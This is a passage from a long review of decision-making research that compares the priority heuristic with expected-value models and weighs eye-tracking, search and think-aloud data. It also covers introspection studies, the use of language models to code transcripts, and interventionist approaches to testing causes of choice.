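The priority heuristic is well suited to these methods because it specifies which figures people compare and when they stop. Johnson, together with Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen, wrote the heuristic out as a list of elementary steps, such as reading a figure or calculating a difference, and used the list to work out which figures someone following it should look at. For example, when the minimum gains settle the choice, that person should look at them more often and for longer than at the maximum gains.

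Johnson and colleagues ran 28 tests of such predictions. By Pachur and colleagues' count, 11 results matched the heuristic's prediction, 3 went the opposite way and 14 were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the heuristic captures some of the variation in attention to the prizes but misses major features of how people search, especially their frequent moves between prizes and their probabilities.

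Pachur and colleagues dispute one of the 28 predictions. Johnson and colleagues had tested whether people look at the minimums more often when the heuristic needs three comparisons than when it needs one. But the heuristic compares the minimums once in each case, so it predicts the same number of looks.

Brandstätter and colleagues agreed that the moves between prizes and probabilities mattered more than the other tests. However, they disputed Johnson and colleagues' claim that earlier research had shown such moves to be dominant. One of the earlier studies had only six participants, four of whom searched by gamble and two by attribute. In another, roughly half of the eye-movement patterns were attribute-wise.

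Their main defence relied on the assumption that people read everything first. For two gambles with two outcomes each, they counted the transitions in that first reading and those that each theory adds:

| Type of transition | First reading (both theories) | Added by heuristic: one comparison | Added by heuristic: two comparisons | Added by heuristic: three comparisons | Added by multiplying and adding |
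|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between a prize and its probability | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Other moves within a gamble | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Same attribute, other gamble | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **7** |

This leaves little to test the heuristic on. When one comparison is enough, seven of the eight transitions it predicts come from the first reading, which would look the same if the person were about to multiply and add instead.

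Pachur and colleagues compared these predictions with the searches of the students in their first experiment, who chose between 24 pairs of gambles with similar expected values. The heuristic needs one comparison for 12 of the pairs, two for six and three for the other six. These are the results for the pairs that need one comparison:

| Type of transition | Heuristic | Multiplying and adding | Random clicking | Observed |
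|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between a prize and its probability | 50% | 57% | 14% | 36% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Same attribute, other gamble | 25% | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Any other move | 0% | 0% | 43% | 20% |

For each of the three types of transition that the theories predict, the observed share was closer to the heuristic's prediction than to its rival's. The same was true for the pairs that need two or three comparisons. On a measure of overall error, the heuristic scored 5.4, multiplying and adding 6.2, and random clicking 6.8. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance.

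This result favours the heuristic, but not by much. About a fifth of the students' moves were of a kind that neither theory predicts. The heuristic also implies that people should open 10 boxes when they need one comparison, 12 when they need two and 14 when they need three. The students opened 13.2, 12.8 and 11.9 on average, so the number fell slightly instead of rising.

The students in this experiment also searched much less by gamble than the people Johnson and colleagues had studied. Pachur and colleagues calculated the corrected index for both experiments. They used percentages of transitions, so N was 100 and random clicking would score 0.54. For problems that need one comparison, SM was 5.1 in the data from Johnson and colleagues and 0.87 in the data from Pachur and colleagues. For problems that need three comparisons, the values were 4.5 and 0.31.

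Pachur and colleagues suggest the design of the screens may explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues had drawn a line between the two gambles, and some other studies had visually grouped each prize with its probability. Pachur and colleagues did neither. They call the explanation speculative, and they didn't test it by showing people the same gambles with and without a line. If it is right, both sides' results partly reflect their own screen designs.

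In a second experiment, 40 students chose one gamble from each of 48 pairs. The heuristic and expected value predicted opposite choices in every pair. In half of the pairs, the expected values were about equal, which made the choice difficult. In the other half, one gamble's expected value was five to six times the other's.

| | Difficult choices | Easy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the heuristic predicted correctly | 62% | 25% |
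| Choices expected value predicted correctly | 38% | 75% |
| Attribute-wise transitions | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| Corrected search index | 1.89 | 2.75 |

The students searched slightly more by attribute when the choice was difficult, as they should if they changed strategy. The difference in the corrected index was statistically reliable but small compared with the change in their choices. Perhaps only a few students changed strategy, or perhaps they made both kinds of choice in much the same way and their answers differed because the gambles did.

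### Prospect theory and the evidence from gaze

People might not multiply and add even if the priority heuristic is wrong. Glöckner and Herbold (2008) tested both ideas with eye tracking in *Information Processing in Decisions under Risk*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2011. Participants chose one gamble from each of 40 pairs. Each gamble had two possible outcomes and no losses. The researchers derived four theories' predictions for people's choices, decision times and information searches.

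Two of the theories were cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic. According to a third, decision field theory, attention moves between attributes, and the differences people notice add up until they favour one gamble strongly enough for people to choose it. The fourth, parallel constraint satisfaction, describes a network of gambles and outcomes that excite and inhibit each other until one gamble is more active than the other.

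Cumulative prospect theory did well at predicting what proportion of people chose each gamble. The results for choices, decision times and gaze all conflicted with the priority heuristic. But the process data suggested that people were not deliberately calculating weighted sums. Glöckner and Herbold concluded that people do trade off prizes against probabilities, but partly through automatic processes. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues cite the study as an example of how a theory can work well as an as-if model but fail as a description of the process.

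Stewart and colleagues summarise the gaze evidence from this experiment and a similar one. People took longer and made more fixations when the gambles were close in value. That is hard to explain if they were multiplying and adding, because the calculation takes the same number of steps however close the values are. The fixations typically lasted only about 200 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a sign of automatic rather than effortful thinking.

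Brief fixations are weaker evidence against a fixed calculation than the effect of close gambles on decision time. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told to deliberate made more fixations than people told to decide intuitively, but not longer ones. Fixations also vary in length between studies, and in *The formation of preference in risky choice* they lasted 407 milliseconds on average. The effect on decision time is not conclusive either, because people who multiply might also check their arithmetic when the answers are close.

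Other eye-tracking results support the idea that people weigh prizes and probabilities in some way. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* found that people paid more attention to outcomes that were more valuable or more likely, and that they mostly moved their gaze between figures in the same gamble. A person who read and multiplied every figure in turn would have no reason to look more at the likelier outcomes.

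Stewart and colleagues looked for patterns in all the eye movements people made, rather than only those that a particular theory predicts. They asked 48 people to make 71 choices, each between two gambles that paid a stated amount or nothing, such as a 50% chance of £200 and a 40% chance of £500. The figures were round, which should have made multiplication easy and encouraged people to look back and forth between each prize and its probability.

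Even so, the pattern of eye movements hardly changed during a choice or between choices. People made more of the same movements when the gambles were similar, and looked more and more at the gamble they eventually chose. Stewart and colleagues consider these findings inconsistent with prospect theory, the priority heuristic and decision field theory, and mostly recommend simplifying the models. People tended to choose the gamble they had looked at more often, regardless of the numbers in the gambles, but the experiment could not show whether looking caused the choice.

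### How much weight to give search data

Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues want process data to count as much as choices in tests of process models, partly because process data are more specific and so give a model more ways to be wrong. A choice between two gambles has only two possible results, but a dozen looks at eight numbers can occur in a huge number of orders.

That is a good reason to collect process data, but a measure deserves equal weight only if researchers know what it means. In the second experiment by Pachur and colleagues, 33.6% of looks went to the maximum outcomes and 18.1% to the minimums. If people look most at what matters most to them, rules that start with the maximum outcomes should predict their choices. They tested four such rules on the choices from their first experiment and on 260 problems from earlier research, and none of the rules predicted choices better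 than chance.

They suggest that people may look again at figures they have forgotten. Two losses of about 800 are easy to remember as one number, but people have to remember losses of 800 and 1,200 separately. In the second experiment, the minimum outcome was also always zero, so people would hardly need to check it.

Researchers can also use process data to set a model's parameters. In *Accounting for outcome and process measures in dynamic decision-making tasks*, Dutt and Gonzalez (2015) did this with a model of learning in which people base choices on their memories of earlier results. They used data from the Technion Prediction Tournament, a competition to predict people's choices, and fitted one version of the model to an outcome measure and another to a process measure. The version fitted to the process measure explained both measures better than the version fitted to the outcome measure,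 and it also did so on a different dataset.

One possible reason is that many combinations of parameters produce about the same choices, and process data help rule some out. For example, two versions of a model might choose the risky option equally often, but one might switch between options on almost every turn. The benefit probably depends on the model having roughly the right steps. If it doesn't, matching the process may make its predictions about choices worse. Dutt and Gonzalez tested only one model, so their result doesn't show how often this benefit occurs.

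The main limit of all these methods is that they record what information people acquire, not how they combine it. Reisen and colleagues list this as a weakness of both Mouselab and eye tracking. Search data are more useful for ruling strategies out than for confirming them. If people never open a box, they can't have used the figure inside it, unless they worked it out from something else. In a gamble with two outcomes, for instance, people can calculate either probability from the other.

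Pachur and colleagues' easy choices show why it is harder to establish which strategy people did use. Expected value predicted 74.9% of these choices, and so did the equal-weight heuristic, which adds up each gamble's possible payoffs and ignores the probabilities. Both rules also lead people to search within gambles, so neither the choices nor the direction of search could distinguish the two rules.

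The number of looks gives some reason to doubt the simpler rule. The students opened boxes about 14 times per problem, and nearly seven of those openings were of the four probability boxes. Someone who only added up the payoffs would have no reason to reread the probabilities. But the students who did reread them may have been multiplying, checking that a prize was not too unlikely, or looking up a number they had forgotten.

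It may be especially hard to see how people combine information if they do it quickly and automatically. Earlier research had found that most people weigh evidence quickly, with little apparent effort, when all of it is openly available. *Fast Weighted Compensatory Information Integration Also in Highly Complex Decisions*, a 2026 conference abstract by Lisovoj and Glöckner, extends this finding to more complex problems. It covers 55,640 choices by 212 people, who were drawing inferences from evidence rather than choosing between gambles. Mouselab removes the open display that seems to make such fast decisions possible, and an eye tracker leaves the display intact but records only where people look.

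## What people's own reports show about their decisions

Records of search and gaze show which numbers people read, but not what they did with them. The people themselves may know. If a student who reread a probability could observe and remember her own thinking, she could say whether she was multiplying or had forgotten the number. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how far people can observe and remember their own thinking.

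### The case against asking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people seemed not to know what had influenced them. In one of their own experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

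Nisbett and Wilson think that people who give a reason for a choice are usually working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than remembering how they chose. People would therefore explain a preference for some stockings by citing a finer knit rather than a place at the end of the table, because the knit is a more plausible reason. Such reports will often be right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but a stranger could have given the same answer.

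Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether strangers give the same answers. They asked women to read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor and to rate the applicant. Five details varied between readers: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The researchers calculated each detail's average effect on each rating by comparing readers who were given the detail with readers who were not. The readers then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had never seen the application guessed how much such details would influence their own judgment.

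| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. People share clear ideas about what shows intelligence, so both groups could answer correctly without introspection. On the other three ratings, both groups gave similar, wrong answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report does not show awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

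Each of these correlations is based on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. But the stockings were identical, so anyone who cited a difference in quality must have been mistaken.

### Giving reasons for the wrong choice

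Wang's test for a storyteller is to report the opposite choice and see whether the reasons are just as persuasive. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had already done something similar to the choosers themselves in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one in each pair. On six trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those six, he used a card trick to swap in the photograph they had rejected.

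Some people had two seconds to look at each pair of faces, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. People noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting the swaps that people mentioned later raises the figure to 26% at most. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked quite different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment showed people had not simply been afraid to mention that something odd was going on.

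Three raters scored all the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. Reasons given after a swap had similar scores to the rest. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, so those features can't have produced the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, such as praising a woman's smile when the face they were now shown looked solemn.

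Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. It shows that a listener can't tell whether a reason is the real one from how sincere or detailed it sounds. Some reasons may still be real, because someone might remember the reason for one choice and make up a reason for another. The photograph also made it easy to answer without remembering anything, since people could describe the face in front of them.

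### What people have in mind to report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately if researchers ask for information they had in mind. On their account, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few items at once. People can say these items aloud while they are still there, but later they have to retrieve them from long-term memory, and they may fail or retrieve the wrong thing. People asked about something that never entered short-term memory can only guess.

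Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will think of intermediate results, such as 315 (7 times 45), before reaching 765, and can say them aloud along the way. Someone who adds 3 and 4 recalls the answer and has no intermediate step to report.

Spoken thoughts could therefore help where search data could not, because people who use different strategies might look at the same figures but would say different things about them. In the earlier choice between $26 for sure and gamble B with a top prize of $60, people who multiply and add should have $20, $12 and $32 in mind at some point. People who follow the priority heuristic should notice that $25 is close to $26 and then turn to the probabilities.

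Practice makes some steps automatic, and Ericsson and Simon expect people to leave those steps out of their reports. If people weigh prizes and probabilities automatically, as Glöckner and Herbold suggest, they may have little to say about it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought a record of someone's spoken thoughts was fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. In the experiment that Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues imagine, few people mention gains and losses from a reference point. If Duncker is right, that omission would be only weak evidence against prospect theory as a process model. Hearing people compare the minimum gains and stop there would be much stronger evidence against it.

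How researchers ask also affects what people report. People thinking aloud say what is already on their minds, but asking them to explain themselves makes them look for reasons, which may lead them to consider things they would otherwise have ignored. Leading questions are another problem, because someone who says yes when asked whether they compared the minimum gains may just be agreeing. An unprompted mention of the comparison is stronger evidence that they made it.

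Ericsson and Simon used this account to reply to Nisbett and Wilson. In many of the experiments in that review, researchers had asked too late, or had asked questions that people could answer without remembering anything. Others had asked for comparisons that nobody could make. For instance, each reader of the job application saw only one version, so she couldn't remember how she would have rated the applicant without the spilled coffee.

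The stockings experiment is harder to dismiss in this way, because the interviewers asked as soon as people had chosen. Ericsson and Simon's theory can still explain the result if people never thought about position and so had nothing about it to remember. But that would support Nisbett and Wilson's important point that something can influence a choice without the chooser being able to report it.

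Both sides also discuss an older experiment by the psychologist N. R. F. Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, he set one cord swinging as if by accident, and most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he questioned them. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it. Nisbett and Wilson point out that some people had also seen a useless hint, Maier twirling a weight on a cord, and that all of them credited that hint instead. They may have left out the real hint because they forgot it, but they must have somehow inferred that the useless one had helped them.

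The evidence is better for reports that people give while they work. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people stated a rule each time they sorted a card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

### Whether talking changes the decision

Even an accurate report is of limited use if people decide differently when they have to talk. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03. Describing or explaining their thoughts made people perform better, which makes it a poor way to study how they decide when nobody asks them to explain. Both kinds of talking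 tended to slow people down.

The result supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. But a person who switched from the priority heuristic to multiplying and adding might get just as many answers right. A stronger test would also compare which problems people find hard, or which figures they look at, when they talk and when they are silent.

### Coding spoken thoughts with language models

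Classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants, because researchers had to transcribe the recordings and classify each remark by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used language models to do this work for 640 people. The participants thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to make 24. The researchers processed the recordings in four steps:

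1. A speech-recognition model transcribed each recording.
2. A language model identified transcripts that had nothing to do with the game, and the researchers discarded them.
3. A language model wrote computer code that turned each remaining transcript into a graph of the player's search.
4. A program checked the graph for errors, such as using a number that was no longer available, and returned any errors to the language model for correction, up to five times.

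Each point in the graph is a set of available numbers, and each link is an operation the player tried. Suppose a player starts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 and says "two times three is six". The graph then has a link from the set {1, 2, 3, 4} to the set {1, 4, 6}.

To check the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. They measured agreement by how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models they tried agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, but the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came close. The humans took a little over eight hours each on average to code 50 trials, so coding all 4,947 usable trials would have taken one person about 816 hours. Claude took less than two hours and cost $74. Language models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, so newer ones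 would probably do better.

Wurgaft and colleagues also had 60 people play in silence. They solved 53% of the problems, and people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to the average time. But the same problems were hard for both groups, which is better evidence than the similar overall scores that talking did not change how people played.

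Agreement with human coders shows that a language model codes transcripts much as a person would, but not that the transcripts are complete. The researchers had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 trials because people said nothing relevant. They also found that 47% of the people who failed problems requiring division had never tried dividing, and took this to mean that many failed because they did not consider it. They may be right, but the finding depends on what people did not say, and Duncker thought such records were least reliable about what they leave out.

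Some findings also depended on which model did the coding. In Claude's graphs, people who worked backwards once from the target, for example by asking how to make 12, solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% when they never did. The pattern was weaker or not statistically significant in the graphs from two other models, although those models made more errors.

Decisions may be harder to code than arithmetic, because a program can detect when a player uses a number that isn't available but can't check a remark such as "I'd rather be safe." Wurgaft and colleagues note that earlier projects on risky choice classified whole statements rather than individual steps. Other researchers have used spoken thoughts to generate models of choice, which they can then test on people's decisions.

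### Comparing reports with choices

People can also report on their decisions afterwards. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such reports are in five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made decisions and 421 were observers.

Each decider made 100 choices, each between two options shown in a table with nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they were real films, and the deciders had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The deciders were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

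Afterwards, the deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and rated how well each one described what they had done. To judge these reports, Morris and colleagues fitted models to each person's choices. The basic model gives each option a value:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is how the option scores on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. The higher an option's value compared with the other's, the more likely the person is to choose it. Each shortcut simplifies the formula:

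- **Single attribute:** one attribute decides, and the other eight weights are zero.
- **Equal weights:** each attribute either counts fully or doesn't count at all.
- **Better or worse:** the person notes only which option has more of an attribute, not how much more.

People can combine some of the shortcuts, which gives six possible methods, including the full formula. The full formula best described only 40% of the deciders.

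| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Deciders who reported the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who used a single attribute could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. They made up about half of the deciders in the studies of homes, but the correlations remained high when they were excluded.

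People knew less about their decision method. Across the studies, 35% to 47% of people reported all three shortcuts correctly, well above the 17% or so expected from guessing. More than half of the people in each study were still wrong about at least one shortcut.

Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. They were much better at predicting how many people would report the correct method, guessing 36% on average.

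### What the observers rule out

Morris and colleagues used observers to apply Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test of awareness. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one decider and then answered the same questions about that person. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

The observers' reports were still less accurate than those of the deciders they watched. The weights they reported had an average correlation with the fitted weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the deciders. The deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the correct method. The deciders can't have relied only on general beliefs about how people choose homes or films and on what anyone could infer from the choices, because the observers had both.

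But the deciders may have had other private information. Someone might remember turning down small flats in the past, or know that she hates them, without observing how she made these particular choices. Nisbett and Wilson had already pointed out that such private facts could give people an advantage over observers.

Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Deciders with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who resembled their decider demographically, although they should have shared more of that person's beliefs. Neither result is decisive, because people can know their own tastes without having rented much, and two people of the same age and sex may want very different homes.

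Nisbett and Wilson had suggested asking people for their weights before they make any choices, which is a more direct control. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. If people's predictions were as accurate as their later reports, knowledge of their own tastes would be enough to explain the accuracy of those reports. Morris and colleagues suggest another test, in which researchers would change how people choose in a way they couldn't easily predict, and then see whether they can report the change. Researchers have also run a parallel experiment on language models.

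### A standard that comes from the same choices

Morris and colleagues could not directly observe how people decided, so they counted a person's report as accurate if it matched a model fitted to that person's choices. They tested the fitting method on simulated deciders whose true weights and shortcuts were known. The fitted weights almost perfectly matched the true ones, and the method identified the correct shortcuts for roughly 80% to 90% of the simulated deciders.

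This shows that 100 choices are enough to recover the weights and usually the method if people use one of the six methods, but not that they do use one. The simulated deciders used the same formulas that the researchers then fitted, which Wilson and Collins warn is a best case. The models also assume that people keep the same weights and method throughout, and that the importance of one attribute doesn't depend on another. Further analyses by Morris and colleagues suggest that people did not depart far from these assumptions.

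Morris and colleagues argue that any mismatch between the models and real people would add noise, so people's reports are probably more accurate than the figures suggest. This is true of random errors, but a model can also estimate the weights correctly while misrepresenting the steps a person took to decide. Suppose someone rejects any home with heavy traffic nearby, and chooses the larger one if both homes pass. The fitted model would probably give large weights to traffic and size, and the person would report caring about both. The correlation between reported and fitted weights would be high even though the person never added up weighted features.

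The correlations are therefore good evidence that people know which attributes matter to them and roughly how much, but not that they know the steps they took. People answered less accurately when asked about shortcuts, which are closer to those steps. Some of the wrong answers are due to errors in the fitting, since even a perfect report would sometimes disagree with the fitted method. But a fitting error rate of 10% to 20% can't account for all of the 53% to 65% of people who got the method wrong.

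Process data could provide a separate check on these reports. If the same tables appeared in Mouselab, people who said they chose only by size should rarely open the boxes for the other eight attributes.

### Why the experiments disagree

Morris and colleagues studied decisions that should be easy to report. A table listed the possible influences, and each was a sensible reason for choosing a home or film. Ericsson and Simon distrust general questions asked after many trials, because people may make up a theory instead of remembering. But they accept that people who do the same thing on every trial may be able to report it directly. The 100 similar choices in the Morris study probably encouraged people to settle on one method.

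In the stockings experiment, the order of the items on a table influenced people's choices, and they had no reason to think about that order. In the experiment with faces, people had to explain in their own words what they liked while looking at a photograph they had not chosen.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report noticeable and plausible influences accurately, so the accurate weights fit their theory. They also allowed that people might sometimes do better than observers because they know their own unusual reactions, but thought such cases might be rare. The deciders did better than the observers for both homes and films, which suggests that private knowledge is more common or more useful than Nisbett and Wilson expected, whether or not it comes from watching oneself decide.

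Older research also suggested that reported weights were less accurate. A 1971 review, mostly of studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, found serious discrepancies between the weights participants reported and the weights fitted to their judgements. Morris and colleagues think such studies probably misjudged people's awareness, because the researchers assumed that everyone used the full formula.

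How far to trust a person's report depends on what it is meant to explain. A shopper who bought the more expensive of two cameras can probably say whether she cares more about picture quality or weight. If she says the camera's place on the shelf made no difference, her answer is much less reliable, and the shop would learn more by moving the camera and seeing whether sales change.

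## Changing a proposed cause to see whether the choice changes

A shop can test whether a camera's position on the shelves affects customers' choices by moving it, but only if nothing else about the sale changes at the same time. That is fairly easy to ensure when moving a camera, but much harder when changing a preference or a mental step, because researchers can change those only indirectly, by altering the options, the instructions or the time available.

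### What counts as an intervention

Woodward (1997) argued in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if other things had been different. On this view, a camera's place on the shelf helps explain why a shopper bought it if the shopper would have bought a different camera had this one been at floor level.

In a later paper, Woodward described an intervention as an idealised experimental manipulation, which changes a proposed cause X from outside. To show that X affects an outcome Y, it has to meet four conditions:

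1. It changes X.
2. It takes full control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is unrelated to anything else that affects Y.

The shop breaks the second condition if its staff keep moving popular cameras back to eye level. It breaks the third if it adds a "special offer" sticker when it moves the camera, and the fourth if it moves the camera just before Christmas, when sales rise anyway.

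Critics have called the theory circular because these conditions already use the idea of one thing affecting another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* devotes a section to this charge. One reply is that the shop needs to know about other causal links, such as whether stickers affect sales, but doesn't need to know about the link it is testing. This is a good defence of the method, but it means an experiment is only as trustworthy as the background knowledge behind it.

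Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, applies the interventionist theory to psychology and counts psychological states among the causes that an intervention might change. He prefers it to theories on which psychologists explain behaviour by citing laws or describing mechanisms. But an intervention can show that something affects a choice without showing the steps by which people reach that choice. If people choose differently when a probability changes, they must be using it somehow, but they could be multiplying by it or just comparing it with another probability.

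### Observing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases in which X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x. The two can differ when X and Y have a common cause.

Suppose 1,000 people choose between two gambles, and half of them like arithmetic. Those who like arithmetic tend to decide slowly and to pick the gamble with the higher expected value.

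| | Share who decide slowly | Pick the higher expected value when slow | Pick the higher expected value when fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people who like arithmetic | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 500 people who don't | 20% | 60% | 50% |

A researcher who only observes will find 500 slow deciders, 400 of whom like arithmetic. Of these 500, 360 + 60 = 420 (84%) pick the option with the higher expected value. Of the 500 fast deciders, 80 + 200 = 280 (56%) do so. Deciding slowly therefore seems to raise the rate of picking that option by 28 percentage points.

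Now suppose the researcher makes everyone decide slowly. Half of the slow deciders will then like arithmetic, instead of four fifths of them:

P(higher value | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

If everyone has to decide fast, the figure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Taking more time raises it by 10 points, and the other 18 points of the difference arise because people who take more time differ from those who don't.

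The researcher could also get the right answer without intervening, by comparing slow and fast deciders separately among people who like arithmetic and people who don't. But this works only if the researcher has also measured any other common causes. Choosing at random who has to decide slowly avoids the problem, because people's tastes don't affect a coin toss.

The studies that inferred intuition from fast choices relied on observed response times, which Krajbich and colleagues showed may only reflect how strongly people prefer one option. Kessler and colleagues instead tracked how the same people's decisions about giving money changed over a minute of deliberation. People became less generous over the minute when giving was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. Differences between quick and slow people can't produce that pattern, because each person made both early and late choices.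 Kessler and colleagues also used control treatments to rule out the possibility that people chose randomly at first and later corrected themselves. Time to think therefore seems to change what people decide, and the direction of the change depends on the price of giving.

### Matching the manipulation to the claim

A useful manipulation changes the cause proposed in one explanation while holding constant the causes proposed in rival explanations. For example, to test whether people give extra weight to losses, an experimenter can change the reference point, the amount from which people count gains and losses. One group starts with nothing and chooses between $20 for sure and an even chance of $45 or nothing. Another group starts with $20 and chooses between keeping it and an even chance of gaining $25 or losing $20. Both groups face the same final amounts.

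Someone who cares only about final amounts will make the same choice in both groups. Someone who counts losses double but otherwise values money at its face value will take the gamble in the first group, where it is worth $22.50 and involves no losses. The same person will refuse it in the second group, because 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 2 × 20 = −7.5.

Kahneman and Tversky had run a similar experiment in 1979 with imaginary money. One group started with 1,000 and chose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more. Another started with 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. In the first group 84% took the sure amount, and in the second 69% took the gamble, although both groups faced the same possible final amounts. The starting point therefore affected the choice, but the experiment does not show that losses matter more than gains, because nobody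 had to weigh a gain against a loss.

An experimenter can test whether people decide on one reason alone by making the other reasons favor a different option. Suppose someone seems to choose homes only by size. The experimenter gives the larger home a worse kitchen, then adds more traffic, then a longer commute. If size is the person's only reason, they should still choose the larger home every time.

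A person who weighs all four attributes may never switch either. If size has a weight of 0.5 and the others have weights of 0.25, 0.12 and 0.06, the other three add up to only 0.43, so they can't outweigh a full difference in size. The experimenter therefore has to shrink the difference in size too. If the homes differ in size by only a tenth of the scale, the larger home's advantage is worth 0.05, and a much worse kitchen should change the choice. A person who still takes the larger home is probably deciding on size alone, or gives the kitchen very little weight.

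Time pressure is a good way to test claims that people use strategies with many steps. If people multiply and add, a short deadline should disrupt their choices, and more so for gambles with five outcomes than for gambles with two. If they stop after comparing the minimum gains, the same deadline should matter much less. Comparing the two kinds of gamble is better than measuring the deadline's overall effect, because hurrying probably makes people more careless whatever strategy they use.

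### Varying expected value and salience separately

Lee, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *Risky decisions are influenced by individual attributes*, tested whether people compare gambles only after combining each prize with its probability, or also compare the prizes and the probabilities directly. Forty men each made 240 choices between a safer gamble, with a higher probability of winning, and a riskier one, with a larger prize. The safer gamble's expected value was 50% or 25% higher than the riskier one's, equal to it, or 25% or 50% lower.

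The researchers varied salience separately. In each pair, one number was at least 1.5 times as large as the next largest number on the screen. In a choice between a 90% chance of €20 and a 30% chance of €60, for example, the 90 stands out and favours the safer gamble, although both gambles have an expected value of €18. If people only compare expected values, the number that stands out should not affect their choice.

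Participants answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of the top corners. The researchers recorded the choice, the time it took, and how far the mouse strayed from a straight line, which they treated as a sign that the other option was attractive too. They expected slower and less direct responses when the standout number favoured the gamble with the lower expected value.

The 23 risk-averse men's response times and mouse movements matched the prediction, but the effect on their choices could have been due to chance. Contrary to the prediction, when the standout number conflicted with expected value, the 13 risk-neutral men responded faster, moved the mouse more directly, and chose the gamble with the higher expected value more often. The four risk-seeking men also responded faster in these cases.

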